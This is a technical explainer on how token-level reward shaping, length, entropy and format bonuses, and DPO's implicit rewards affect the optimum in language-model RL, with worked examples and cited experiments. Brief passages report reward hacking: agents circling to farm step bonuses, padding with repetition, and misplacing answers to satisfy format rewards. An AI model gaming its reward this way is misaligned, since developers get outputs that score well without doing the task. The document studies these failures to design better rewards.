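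E[∇ log π(y_t | x, y_{<t}) · f_k] = 0 for k < t,

since f_k is a constant when the policy chooses y_t, and the gradients of the log-probabilities average to zero over the possible choices. But if f_k depends on y_t, the average need not be zero. Dropping f_k then leaves out part of the effect of choosing y_t, and the estimate is biased.

Suppose two responses, D and E, start with the same token and differ only in the second. D scores 1.0 and E scores 0.8, the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and β is 0.5. Most of the attention falls on the first token in D and on the second in E.

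| Response | Score | First token's share | Second token's share | Reward-to-go at second token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| E | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The totals are correct, and the true optimum gives D a probability of 0.599. But the algorithm chooses the second token by comparing 0.1 with 0.6, which leaves out the rise in the first token's reward from 0.2 to 0.9 when D's second token is chosen. It therefore favours E and settles at a probability of 0.269 for D. The average score is then 0.854, below the untrained reference policy's 0.9.

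A value network cannot correct this bias, because the estimate it subtracts for the shared opening is the same for D and E. Crediting every token with the full total would remove the bias, but then how a method divides the score would no longer affect the update.

The even split has the same problem, because each token's share depends on the final length. If a response stops at the tenth token, the reward-to-go there is a tenth of the score, but if it continues to 100 tokens, the reward-to-go at the tenth is 91% of the score. When two such responses have the same score, the update favours the longer one if the score is positive and the shorter one if it is negative.

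Chan and colleagues did not measure this bias. Their gains suggest that it mattered less than the benefits of earlier feedback in those tasks, but don't show that it was small.

### RUDDER's causal condition

Reinforcement learning researchers described this distinction before anyone applied redistribution to language models. In *RUDDER*, Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) define a redistribution as any procedure that spreads an episode's return over its steps while keeping the sum, or at least the expected sum, the same. They prove that every such procedure preserves the optimal policies, even if its rewards depend on later events.

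Arjona-Medina and colleagues separately define a redistribution as causal if the expected reward at a step is the same whether one knows the whole episode or only the part up to that step. ABC is not causal, since knowing the rest of a response changes the share its first token receives. They also point out that look-ahead advice, a form of shaping whose rewards depend on the next action, cannot be used directly to select the current action because it is not causal.

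RUDDER trains a recurrent network to predict the final return at every step, and rewards each step with the change in the prediction. A correction at the end makes up for any prediction error, so the rewards add up to the actual return. Arjona-Medina and colleagues also considered two methods that trace a finished prediction back to individual steps. They preferred using changes in the prediction because the other two methods use information from later steps, which tends to make the rewards noisy.

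With perfect predictions, the expected future reward is zero, and each step immediately receives the change in expected return that it causes. In the example, the expected score after the shared first token is 0.9 under the reference policy, so the second token receives 0.1 in D and −0.1 in E. These rewards differ by 0.2, as do the scores of the two responses, so the algorithm favours the right response.

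RUDDER learned faster than a PPO baseline in 32 of 52 Atari games and ended with higher scores in 29. It improved most clearly in games with long delays between actions and rewards. Arjona-Medina and colleagues caution that redistribution can introduce spurious rewards.

### RED scores every prefix

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, apply the same idea to text without training a new predictor. A standard reward model produces a representation at every token but uses only the last one for its score. RED (short for reward redistribution) applies the scoring layer at every position, and rewards each token with the change:

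reward for y_t = r(x, y_{≤t}) − r(x, y_{<t}).

The intermediate scores cancel, so the token rewards sum to r(x,y) − r(x), where r(x) is the score of the prompt with no response. For a given prompt, the same r(x) is subtracted from every response's score, so RED meets the constant-sum condition and is exactly invariant. Mixing in the original score subtracts only a fraction of r(x), which also preserves invariance. Unlike ABC's potential, RED's depends only on the text so far, and it ends at zero because the token rewards replace the final score rather than add to it.

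The rewards are also causal if the reward model reads from left to right. The Markov property requires a reward to depend only on the current state and action. These rewards satisfy it because the state in the token MDP contains the whole text so far, which is enough to compute both scores, although Li and colleagues describe them as violating it.

With RED, the reward-to-go at token t is r(x,y) − r(x, y_{<t}), the final score minus the score of the text before that token. RED therefore uses the reward model's score for the unfinished response as a baseline, and subtracting it cannot bias the gradient, even if that score is poor. It may well be poor, because preference data on complete responses doesn't determine how a model should score fragments. Li and colleagues tested the effect of poor scores by adding random noise to the token rewards and adjusting the last reward to keep the total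 unchanged. RED still outperformed ordinary training when the noise was as large as the natural variation among the token rewards.

On Nectar, a question-answering dataset, LLaMA-7B reached an average reward of 1.455 with ordinary PPO, 3.475 with RED and −0.428 with ABC. GPT-4 preferred RED's answers to the starting model's in 59.5% of cases, compared with 33.5% for PPO and 28.5% for ABC. GPT-4 had also produced Nectar's rankings, so it was not an independent judge. On Reddit summaries, switching from PPO to RED raised the same model's reward only from 0.218 to 0.222. With Llama 3, the switch raised the reward from 1.883 to 1.986, but the share of cases in which GPT-4 preferred the trained model to the starting model fell from 79% to 78.5%.

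Li and colleagues suggest that ABC did badly on Nectar because attention weights don't reflect what determines the score. The bias from later tokens is another possible cause, and their experiments cannot be used to tell which is responsible.

They also prove that RED leaves exact advantages unchanged, so its gains must come from better estimates during training. Their results with another algorithm, RLOO, are harder to explain. Standard RLOO compares a response's total reward with the totals of other responses to the same prompt. RED's r(x) cancels in that comparison, so RED should have no effect. The rise on Nectar from −0.079 to 0.253 must come from an implementation that uses the token rewards separately, or from chance differences between runs.

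### Shapley credit

*SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides the score among tokens, phrases or sentences using Shapley values, a game-theory method for sharing a group's earnings among its members. The reward model scores versions of the response with some of these parts blanked out. Each part's share is the average change in score when it is added, over all possible orders of adding the parts.

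Shapley shares sum to the reward model's score by construction, provided that a completely blank response scores zero. Cao and colleagues prove that the objective stays the same by showing that every response keeps its total reward and the KL penalty is unchanged. This argument is sound and doesn't need a potential function. Shapley shares can be negative, so the phrase "disturbing to sit through" can receive negative reward in a positive film review.

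But the shares still depend on the finished response, and negative shares can make the bias worse. Suppose a sentiment model scores "not" alone at 0, "bad" at −1, "good" at 1, "not bad" at 0.6 and "not good" at −0.6. In "not bad", the word "not" contributes 0 if it is added first and 1.6 if it is added second, so its share is the average, 0.8. The share of "bad" is the average of −1 and 0.6, or −0.2. By the same calculation, "not good" gives −0.8 to "not" and 0.2 to "good". Once the policy has written "not", the reward-to-go is −0.2 for "bad" and 0.2 for "good", so training favours "not good" even though it scores 1.2 lower than "not bad".

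Mixing in the original score helps. Cao and colleagues gave the Shapley rewards a weight of 0.8 in two of their three tasks. That weight would change the two numbers to −0.04 and 0.04, but the order is right only below a weight of 0.75. Treating "not bad" as one unit also solves the problem within the phrase, though not between phrases.

Exact Shapley values for N parts require scores for 2^N combinations, so SCAR groups the parts and uses an approximation whose compute grows with N². For summaries, 1,000 training steps took 48 GPU hours with tokens as the parts and 7 with phrases.

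SCAR raised the average test reward over ordinary PPO from 6.86 to 9.27 on film reviews, from 1.60 to 4.35 on summaries and from 6.93 to 7.31 in dialogue. Automatic judges preferred SCAR to ordinary PPO 61.2% of the time on summaries and 56.3% in dialogue, and to ABC 60.3% and 54.9% of the time. SCAR needs a reward model that can score text with gaps, so it can't use automatic checks that grade only a final answer.

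### Searching for the best division

Koo and colleagues divide the score using Shapley values, attention weights and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the scores of partly masked responses. They search for the best weights for combining these methods. They convert the Shapley and LIME values into positive shares that sum to one, then mix them with the original score using weights that also sum to one, so the total is unchanged.

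Converting the values to positive shares removes negative credit but prevents the reversal in the last example. The reward-to-go becomes 0.161 for "bad" and −0.439 for "good", which is the right order, although the gap is half what it should be. Reversals like the one between D and E are still possible. Koo and colleagues' invariance proof has the same flaw as ABC's, because its potential uses values computed from the finished response. Invariance still holds exactly, because the totals are unchanged.

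The weights come from Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of earlier trials to choose what to try next. Each of the 25 trials trained the policy on 80 samples and measured its reward on held-out prompts. Since every choice of weights has the same KL-regularised optimum, the search can only make training work better, not find a better objective.

On a helpfulness dataset, ordinary training reached a test reward of 5.94, ABC reached 6.24, and the best combination found by the search, Shapley values with LIME, reached 6.58. Adding attention weights to that combination lowered the reward to 5.74, below ordinary training, even though the search could have excluded them by setting their coefficient to zero. Koo and colleagues attribute the drop to running too few trials for the larger search space.

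## Which common per-token bonuses and penalties add a new goal?

Nearly all common per-token bonuses and penalties add a new goal. Bonuses for length, layout or milestones add to the reward model's score instead of redistributing it, and they usually add more to some responses than to others. The KL penalty also varies between responses, but it is part of the objective that shaping is supposed to preserve.

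### Flat bonuses and costs

A developer who wants fuller answers might add the same small reward c to every token. This looks neutral, since it favours no token over another. But a response of L tokens collects cL, so the total is constant only if every response to the prompt has the same length. In the three-response example, A and C have two tokens and B has four. With β = 0.5, the optimal probabilities are:

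| Reward per token | A | B | C | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.696 | 0.210 | 0.094 | 2.42 |
| −0.1 | 0.631 | 0.284 | 0.085 | 2.57 |
| 0 | 0.554 | 0.371 | 0.075 | 2.74 |
| +0.1 | 0.468 | 0.468 | 0.063 | 2.94 |
| +0.2 | 0.381 | 0.568 | 0.052 | 3.14 |

A per-token bonus of 0.1 ties A and B, because B's two extra tokens exactly make up for its lower score. A bonus of 0.2 puts B ahead. A per-token penalty widens A's lead over B, but because C is as short as A, the penalty also makes C more likely, even though C scores zero.

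Each extra token multiplies a response's odds by exp(c/β). Charging the whole cost at the last token gives the same totals, so it has the same optimum. (Dividing a preference loss by length is a different operation, since it rescales DPO's token rewards instead of adding to them.)

Tokens cost money, so a developer may well want to trade some quality for brevity. A length penalty is then a legitimate part of the goal, but the developer has to choose its size as carefully as the other parts.

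### What length rewards did in training

*To Think or Not to Think* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a flat per-token bonus and a flat per-token penalty on Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. It trained the models on mathematics with GRPO, giving 1 for a correct answer and either adding L/L_max as the bonus or subtracting it as the penalty, where L/L_max is the fraction of the maximum length that the response used.

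With the bonus, responses quickly became much longer and stayed long. The share that contained a final answer fell to about 0.35 for the smallest model and 0.4 for the largest, while accuracy among responses with an answer hardly changed. The drop in answers is unsurprising because a response that reaches the length limit without answering earns 1.0, while a correct response that uses a tenth of the limit earns only 1.1. Much of the later growth in length seems to have been repetition, judging by how often phrases typical of repeated checking appeared.

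The penalty had less predictable effects. The largest model's responses became shorter and stayed accurate. The 4-billion-parameter model's responses also shrank at first, then grew again as wrong answers got longer and fewer responses reached an answer. The smallest model's response length collapsed after about 35 steps. But shorter reasoning often came with higher accuracy on questions that a model had originally solved 25–50% of the time, so an added goal can sometimes help the original one.

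In *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026), a model with 1 billion parameters earned 1 for a correct answer and lost 0.005 per token. After 50 steps, its average response on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, had shrunk from 78.4 to 29.4 tokens, and its accuracy had fallen from 53.9% to 35.6%. The combined reward still rose, from 0.539 − 0.392 = 0.147 to 0.356 − 0.147 = 0.209. An exactly optimal model would still give a long correct answer rather than a short wrong one, since correctness is worth 1 and saving 49 tokens only 0.245. But a small model presumably learns brevity much more easily than arithmetic.

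Training with a length penalty can also give poor results even by the reward that includes the penalty. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, trained Qwen3-1.7B with a penalty of 0.3 times the response's length as a fraction of an 8,192-token limit. The last column below applies the reward, including this penalty, to their averages on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, but leaves out a separate reward for format.

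| Training steps | Accuracy | Average tokens | Approximate reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.8% | 5,553 | 0.685 |
| 400 | 86.8% | 3,279 | 0.748 |
| 1,200 | 68.0% | 561 | 0.659 |

Up to step 400, accuracy fell slightly while responses became much shorter, a tradeoff the reward favored. After that, the combined reward fell too, so the new goal cannot fully explain the decline. Lee and colleagues blame how GRPO divides rewards by their spread within a group. If every response in a group is wrong, their rewards differ only because of length, and the division can turn a tiny difference into a large update. They report that even a weight of 0.01 on the length of wrong answers caused a collapse, whereas rewarding brevity only in correct answers avoided this.

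The evidence for this cause is weaker than it looks. One of the two runs that rewarded brevity only in correct answers also collapsed. The formula printed for the runs with small weights penalizes short wrong answers more than long ones, which is the opposite of the pressure described in the paper's explanation.

Milder trade-offs are common. In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a length penalty on the whole response cut the average length by over 56% and lowered the MATH-500 score by 3.9 points. According to the technical report for *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a large open-weight model, removing the length constraint from its reward raised its scores above the published ones.

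Response length can change during training even when no reward depends on it directly. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), responses shrank almost to nothing under plain GRPO and grew without limit when training added rewards for reasoning steps but no length penalty. A change in length therefore doesn't prove that a developer added a length bonus, but summing the token rewards over complete responses can.

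### The KL penalty is part of the objective

The per-token KL penalty also fails the constant-sum condition, because its total over a response, −β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), varies between responses once the policy differs from the reference. But this total is already part of the KL-regularised objective, so the penalty adds no new goal, and leaving it out would change the existing one. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the reference policy as a prior that the reward updates, and together they define the distribution that training should reach.

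The choice of β therefore affects the goal as well as the stability of training. Some programs subtract the penalty from the token rewards, and others put it in the loss. A developer who accidentally does both doubles β, which in the example would lower A's optimal probability from 0.554 to 0.457. When β is zero, as *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, the objective no longer depends on the starting model, and training can erase what that model knew.

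Changing the KL penalty's weight for only some tokens also changes the objective. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026) do this to shorten reasoning. They define the core of a response as the stretches where the model gave its tokens unusually high probability. When a correct response exceeds its length budget, they remove the KL penalty from all tokens outside the core and add a term that makes those tokens less likely. A second version leaves the KL penalty unchanged, but gives confident core tokens in correct responses a bonus and penalizes the other tokens when the response is too long.

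On four mathematics benchmarks, the first version cut an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's average response from 6,252 to 1,476 tokens, while accuracy went from 61.9% to 62.7%. The second version reached 68.3% accuracy with an average of 2,313 tokens, but it lowered a 0.6-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 40.7% to 36.3%. The larger model's gain may be partly due to the test's 8,192-token limit. Before training, its responses to the hardest benchmark averaged 7,737 tokens, so many were probably cut off.

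### Entropy bonuses

An entropy bonus rewards the policy for staying uncertain about the next token, so that it keeps exploring. Since the bonus depends on the policy, the constant-sum condition does not apply directly, but the new objective still has an exact solution. The expected sum of the token entropies equals the entropy of the distribution over whole responses. If the bonus has weight α, the optimal probability of a response is proportional to

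π_ref(y|x)^(β/(α+β)) × exp(r(x,y)/(α+β)).

The bonus weakens the reward's influence, just as a larger β would. In the example, α = 0.1 moves the optimum to 0.525, 0.376 and 0.099. The bonus also flattens the reference policy, which the example doesn't show because its three reference probabilities are equal. Suppose α equals β, and the reference policy makes some string of gibberish a million times less likely than a sensible response with the same reward. With the bonus, the gibberish is only a thousand times less likely. There are far more gibberish strings than sensible ones, and the number of possible strings grows exponentially with length, so a large enough bonus moves the optimum toward long, incoherent responses.

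The formula is only a guide to real training, because most programs raise the entropy at each sampled token without counting the effect on later tokens. Still, training runs fail much as the formula suggests. In *Revisiting Entropy Regularization* (2025), accuracy dropped suddenly and response length rose sharply at a weight of 0.1. The safe range can be narrow. In *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model trained without trouble at a weight of 0.001, but its entropy exploded by step 40 at 0.005. *TRE* (2026) found that a mild bonus helped when the limit on response length was short and hurt when it was long. One reason, according to *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* (2026), is that the bonus acts once per token, so the pressure toward irrelevant words accumulates over the response. As a remedy, *On Entropy Control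 in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) measures entropy over a smaller set of tokens instead of the whole vocabulary.

### Repetition penalties and format rewards

A repetition penalty subtracts a fixed amount of reward for each repeated token or phrase, so its total depends on how much a response repeats itself. Developers often add one to counter the side effects of a bonus. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), a length-based reward led a model to pad its reasoning on hard questions with repetition. Penalizing repeated word sequences shortened the reasoning and improved results on later tests. The penalty worked best when applied to the repeated tokens instead of the whole response, presumably because the model could more easily learn what to avoid. *Gazal-R1* (2025), a medical model, needed a similar penalty on repeated three-word phrases after length rewards had encouraged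 padding.

Two additions that each change the optimum can cancel each other out. Suppose every token earns 0.1, two of B's four tokens are repeats, and each repeat costs 0.1. A and C gain 0.2 each, and B also gains 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, so the original optimum returns. This works only if every extra token is a repeat, which is seldom true. A longer response that says something new keeps its length bonus, and the penalty also applies to appropriate repetition, such as a song's chorus.

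Format rewards add a fixed amount f to responses with a required layout, such as reasoning and answer in separate tags. This multiplies the odds of a compliant response over a noncompliant one by exp(f/β) and leaves the odds between two compliant responses unchanged. The optimum hardly moves if the reference policy already uses the layout almost every time, but the size of f matters more when compliance is rare. Lee and colleagues gave correct format a reward of 1 in their experiments, so a wrong answer in the right tags earned as much as a right answer without them.

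A reward for correct layout can also fail to enforce the layout's purpose. *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (2025) describes models trained on medical multiple-choice questions that gave the answer at the start of the reasoning section, or put their reasoning outside the tags. But *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) trained a model on maths problems using only format and length, without any correct answers, and its performance still improved. Early responses repeated answer boxes, but this stopped within 15 steps, and a model trained on correctness did the same at first.

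### One-time and repeated milestone bonuses

Milestone bonuses reward progress, such as picking up a key or calling the right tool. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) distinguish bonuses an agent can earn once from those it can keep earning. They had a language model write reward functions for agents in MiniGrid, a set of grid puzzles. In one puzzle, where the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, a generated function gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. The agent walked in circles to collect this reward and solved the puzzle only about 5% of the time, much like the failure of Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle.

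A one-time bonus prevents this kind of accumulation, but Wang and colleagues note that it can still change which course of action is best. The constant-sum condition shows by how much. A single bonus of 0.2 that only B earns multiplies B's odds by exp(0.2/0.5) = 1.49. This gives A and B a probability of 0.468 each, the same as a flat bonus of 0.1 does. Unlike a one-time bonus, a repeated bonus has no fixed limit, because its total can grow for as long as the response continues.

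On the key-and-door puzzle, agents succeeded in 2.3% of attempts without any bonus, 58.3% with the language model's first reward function, and 97.6% after up to three rounds of revision. Each revision drew on a short test run and warnings about typical mistakes. With general advice but no specific warnings, agents still reached 87.6%, and the gap between that and 97.6% could be due to chance. One warning fired when an agent earned a high shaped reward but rarely succeeded. On another puzzle, switching this warning off raised success from 71% to 100%, though each condition had only three runs. A high bonus total early in training can reflect real progress rather than exploitation of the reward.

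A developer who wants the early feedback without the new goal can subtract the bonus at the end of every response that earned it, which is equivalent to potential-based shaping with the final potential set to zero. The developer can also phase the bonus out. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) gives its planning agents partial credit for two epochs (passes through the training data), a coarser reward for two more, and a reward based only on success or failure in the last epoch. That final stage has the original optimum, although one epoch may not be enough to undo habits from the earlier stages.

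### A length predictor as a potential

In *Length Value Model*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose a way to use information about length without rewarding length. They train a separate network to predict how much text remains in an unfinished response. During this training, each token gets a reward of −(1 − γ), where the discount factor γ is below 1. A state with n tokens left then has the value −(1 − γ^n), which is close to −1 when many tokens remain and reaches 0 at the end. The training targets come from the lengths of sampled responses, so no one has to label them.

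Zhang and colleagues distinguish two uses of this network in reinforcement learning. Adding the length penalty itself to the reward creates a new goal, while using the network's prediction as a potential can avoid this. The potential must be zero at the end of every response and stay fixed during training, and the shaping term and the return must use the same discount.

The last requirement is easy to get wrong in preference training, which usually has no discount even though the predictor needs one. The table uses a predictor with γ = 0.9 that is accurate for the reference policy, so its value at the prompt is −0.241. The third column omits the discount from the shaping term, and the fourth wrongly includes it.

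| Response | Added token rewards, no discount | Added total, no discount | Added total, discount in shaping only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.141, +0.100 | 0.241 | 0.251 |
| B | −0.030, +0.081, +0.090, +0.100 | 0.241 | 0.297 |
| C | +0.141, +0.100 | 0.241 | 0.251 |

Without the discount, B's first token receives a small penalty because it leads to a longer response, and its later tokens make up the difference. With mismatched discounts, B gains 0.046 more than A, so shaping meant to signal progress toward the end of the response instead rewards length.

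Freezing the predictor is safe but stricter than necessary. The constant-sum condition still holds if the predictor changes only between batches, because all responses to a prompt within a batch receive the same total. A frozen predictor becomes less accurate as the policy moves away from the one it learned from, which makes its feedback less useful but doesn't change the optimum.

A true potential cannot shorten the optimal policy's responses. In the example, the average length at the optimum is 2.74 tokens with or without it. If responses end up shorter than at the original optimum, either training stopped early or one of the requirements failed. A developer who wants shorter responses even at the optimum has to penalize length.

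Zhang and colleagues have not tried the potential in reinforcement learning. Their experiments use the predictor to steer already trained models toward tokens that lead to shorter responses, accepting lower quality in exchange. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters scored 60.0% using 6,595 tokens on average. A version trained with a length penalty scored 51.3% with 5,599 tokens, and the original model scored 54.2% when steered to 5,611 tokens. The competition has only 30 problems, so the 2.9-point gap between steering and the length penalty is less than one problem.

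## What token-level reward does DPO learn?

At its exact optimum, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) gives each token a reward equal to its advantage under the KL-regularised objective. These token rewards are a shaped version of the scores that people's choices imply, so they leave the optimal policy unchanged. Many other token rewards would lead to the same choices, so we can't infer from them which words people liked. Real datasets are too sparse for training to reach that optimum, so in practice each token's reward depends heavily on how the network generalises.

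### The DPO loss

DPO fits a reward and trains a policy in one step. It starts from the rearranged exact solution, r(x,y) = β log(π\*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). The last term is the same for both responses in a comparison, so it cancels from the Bradley–Terry formula. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov and colleagues therefore put the policy in training, π, in place of π\* and minimise the average of

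−log σ(β log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)])

over pairs in which a person chose y_w and rejected y_l. This is the usual reward-model loss, except that the score is now β log(π/π_ref), the DPO implicit reward.

For each preference pair, DPO's gradient pushes the probability of the chosen response (y_w) up and that of the rejected response (y_l) down, weighted by σ(implicit reward of y_l − implicit reward of y_w). The weight is 0.5 at the start, when the policy equals the reference, and falls to about 0.05 once the chosen response's implicit reward is 3 higher than the rejected one's. In Rafailov's experiments, the model could degenerate without this weighting.

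In the three-response example, the implicit rewards at the optimum are 0.254 for A, 0.054 for B and −0.746 for C. Each is the original score minus 0.746, so the differences between responses are the same as before.

Like the KL penalty, DPO's implicit reward splits into one term per token, β log(π/π_ref) evaluated at that token. Any policy's log-ratio splits this way, so the split alone does not show what the terms mean.

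### Why the token reward is an advantage

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q\**, supply that argument by deriving DPO in the token MDP. Let r(s,a) be any token-level reward, and let s′ be the state that follows when the policy adds token a to state s. The best achievable value of a state, counting future KL penalties, satisfies

V\*(s) = β log Σ_a π_ref(a|s) exp([r(s,a) + V\*(s′)]/β),

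with V\* = 0 once the response is finished. This is a soft Bellman equation. A Bellman equation defines the value of a state through the values of the states that can follow it, and "soft" means that a smooth average favouring the best tokens replaces the maximum. As β approaches zero, the average approaches the maximum.

The optimal policy chooses each token with probability

π\*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp([r(s,a) + V\*(s′) − V\*(s)]/β).

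Taking logarithms gives the paper's central result:

β log(π\*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) = r(s,a) + V\*(s′) − V\*(s).

The right-hand side is the token's immediate reward, plus the value of the state after the token, minus the value of the state before it. This is the token's advantage, excluding its own KL penalty. It is also the reward after potential-based shaping, with V\* as the potential and no discount.

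Adding up the token rewards along a response cancels every intermediate value and leaves r(x,y) − V\*(x), where r(x,y) is the sum of the original token rewards and V\*(x) is the value at the prompt. V\*(x) equals β log Z(x), the term that cancelled from the loss. It is the same for every response to the prompt, so subtracting it meets the constant-sum condition. In the three-response example, the reward model gives its score at the end of the response, but DPO gives the full totals of 0.254, 0.054 and −0.746 to the first tokens of A, B and C, which decide the outcome, and zero to later tokens.

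*From r to Q\** also concludes that a language model is always optimal for some token reward. This is true of any policy, so it doesn't show that the model has learned human preferences. For example, if a policy is trained on preference labels chosen by coin flip, and its own log-ratios are used as the token reward, then every V\* is zero and that policy is optimal. The paper acknowledges that the training data determines how close the learned advantages come to the true ones.

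The paper's definition of equivalent token rewards needs a condition on the final potential. As written, two token rewards are equivalent if they differ by potential-based shaping. In text, every token reward is a difference of potentials, so all token rewards would be equivalent. The theorem that follows adds the condition by setting V\* to zero at the end of every response.

### Two token rewards, one policy

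Preference comparisons determine only the total reward of each response. As an example of what this means for DPO, suppose someone asks for the capital of Australia, and the answer has two tokens, "Certainly" or "Possibly" followed by "Canberra" or "Sydney". The reference policy gives each of the four answers a probability of 1/4, and β is 0.5. People's choices imply total rewards of 1.0 for "Certainly Canberra", 0.6 for "Possibly Canberra", 0.2 for "Possibly Sydney" and 0 for "Certainly Sydney".

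One token reward consistent with these scores, the end-only reward, assigns the whole score to the city. Another, the caution reward, assigns −0.5 to "Certainly" and 0.3 to "Possibly", and adjusts the reward on the city so that the total still equals the score.

| Token | End-only reward | Caution reward | DPO reward at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Certainly" | 0 | −0.5 | 0.120 |
| "Possibly" | 0 | 0.3 | −0.158 |
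| "Canberra" after "Certainly" | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.283 |
| "Sydney" after "Certainly" | 0 | 0.5 | −0.717 |
| "Canberra" after "Possibly" | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.161 |
| "Sydney" after "Possibly" | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.239 |

Both rewards predict that people will choose "Certainly Canberra" over "Possibly Sydney" 69% of the time, and their predictions match for every other pair. They also share an optimal policy, which produces "Certainly Canberra" 56% of the time and "Certainly Sydney" 8%. The caution reward penalizes "Certainly" by 0.5, but V\* after that word is 1.217, compared with 0.717 under the end-only reward, so the difference cancels the penalty. Someone who knew DPO's token rewards perfectly therefore still couldn't tell whether people dislike the word "Certainly" or don't mind it.

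DPO divides each answer's score among its tokens in the only way that lets next-token probabilities sum to one in every state. This division depends on the reference policy as well as on people's choices. If the reference policy followed "Certainly" with "Sydney" 90% of the time, the DPO reward for "Certainly" would drop from 0.120 to −0.105, with no change in any answer's score, because "Certainly" would more often lead to a confident mistake.

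This assumes enough data to fix the score of every response. A real dataset compares only a tiny fraction of the possible responses to any prompt, so it doesn't determine the policy. Suppose the only comparison is between "Certainly Canberra" and "Possibly Sydney", with the same implied gap of 0.8. One policy could fit it by raising "Certainly" to 83% and leaving the two cities equally likely. Another could leave the first token even and raise "Canberra" to 83% after either opening. Both give the compared answers probabilities of 42% and 8%, so their DPO loss is identical. But "Certainly Sydney" has a probability of 42% under the first policy and 8% under the second. How the network spreads credit over tokens therefore affects what it writes, and the comparison gives no reason to favour either result.

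Separate reward models have even more freedom, because their scores for unfinished text don't have to correspond to probabilities. Rashid, Wu and colleagues prove in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) that a reward model trained only on complete responses can give unfinished ones any scores. In their extreme example, every unfinished response scores zero, and the whole score appears at the last token. Steering generation with such a model wouldn't change the reference policy's choices until the final token. DPO can't fit most scores this way, because a policy that matched the reference until the last token would usually give complete responses the wrong probabilities.

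To address this, Rashid and colleagues also train on unfinished responses, treating the opening of a chosen response as better than the opening of a rejected one. The resulting scores predict which opening belongs to the response people chose. But using them to pick tokens no longer gives the optimum of a single KL-regularised objective. Instead, each token's probability is proportional to a ratio of two optimal policies for openings of different lengths.

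### What the 2024 experiments showed

*From r to Q\** looked for credit assignment in the language model Pythia 2.8B after DPO training on summaries of Reddit posts. In one post, a job applicant had named a salary range of $38,000 to $45,000 and received an offer of $38,000. The researchers altered a correct summary so that the offer became $250,000 and the entry-level job became a management position. DPO's token rewards identified both errors, while rewards for the other tokens changed little. The appendix has two more cases, in which the errors are "busted knee" and "iPhone".

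The paper describes this evidence as qualitative and calls for larger studies. Three examples cannot show how often DPO finds an error, and they could also have another explanation. A policy that had only become more confident in the reference model's most likely tokens would also give low rewards to unlikely ones, including inserted mistakes, without having learned anything about accuracy.

Later papers differ on how well DPO assigns credit to individual tokens. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) treats this ability as demonstrated, while *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) accepts it only "to some extent". *T-REG* (2024) objects that token rewards derived from whole-response training often lack direct guidance. The thesis *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) shows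 a pair of responses in which DPO's token rewards were nearly uniform. They were lower for several wrong tokens, such as an incorrect "13", but did not reflect subtler differences. *Se-DPO* (2026) tracked the 20% of tokens with the largest implicit rewards and found that the ranking of tokens can also shift during training.

The other main experiment used beam search, which extends several partial responses in parallel and keeps the most probable ones. The derivation implies that searching for high-probability text under the optimal policy is the same as searching for high reward with the KL penalty included. On 256 held-out prompts, GPT-4 compared the model's summaries with the ones people had preferred. Keeping five beams instead of one raised the win rate by 10–15%. With more beams, summaries became far longer and the win rate fell, even though GPT-4 tends to favour length. Rafailov and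 colleagues interpret this as over-optimisation of an imperfect reward, which fits their theory. But GPT-4 judged whole summaries, so the results don't show that individual token rewards were correct.

The same theory explains why DPO often makes even the chosen responses less likely. Averaged over responses from the reference policy, the implicit reward is −β KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is negative whenever the policies differ. In the three-response example, it averages −0.146. Developers commonly build the reference policy by first training on the chosen responses. If that policy reproduces the distribution of chosen responses, their average implicit reward has to fall, though the rejected responses' average can fall further. When the researchers skipped this initial training, the average implicit reward showed little trend, and the chosen responses kept positive rewards.

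### When people judge by regret

The derivation so far assumes that people compare the rewards that responses collect. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proposed that they instead compare regret, which is how far each piece of behaviour falls short of the best available. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with an agent that loses 1 point per step on the way to a goal. The agent loses 2 points on each of two short paths, but one follows an optimal route and has a regret of 0, while the other has a regret of 4. People would presumably favour the optimal path, even though both collect the same reward.

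If choices follow regret, a program meant to learn a reward learns optimal advantages instead. Knox and colleagues prove, in a setting without a KL penalty, that using the exact advantages as rewards preserves the set of optimal policies. The best action in each state has an advantage of zero and all others have negative advantages, so choosing the action with the highest immediate reward is optimal.

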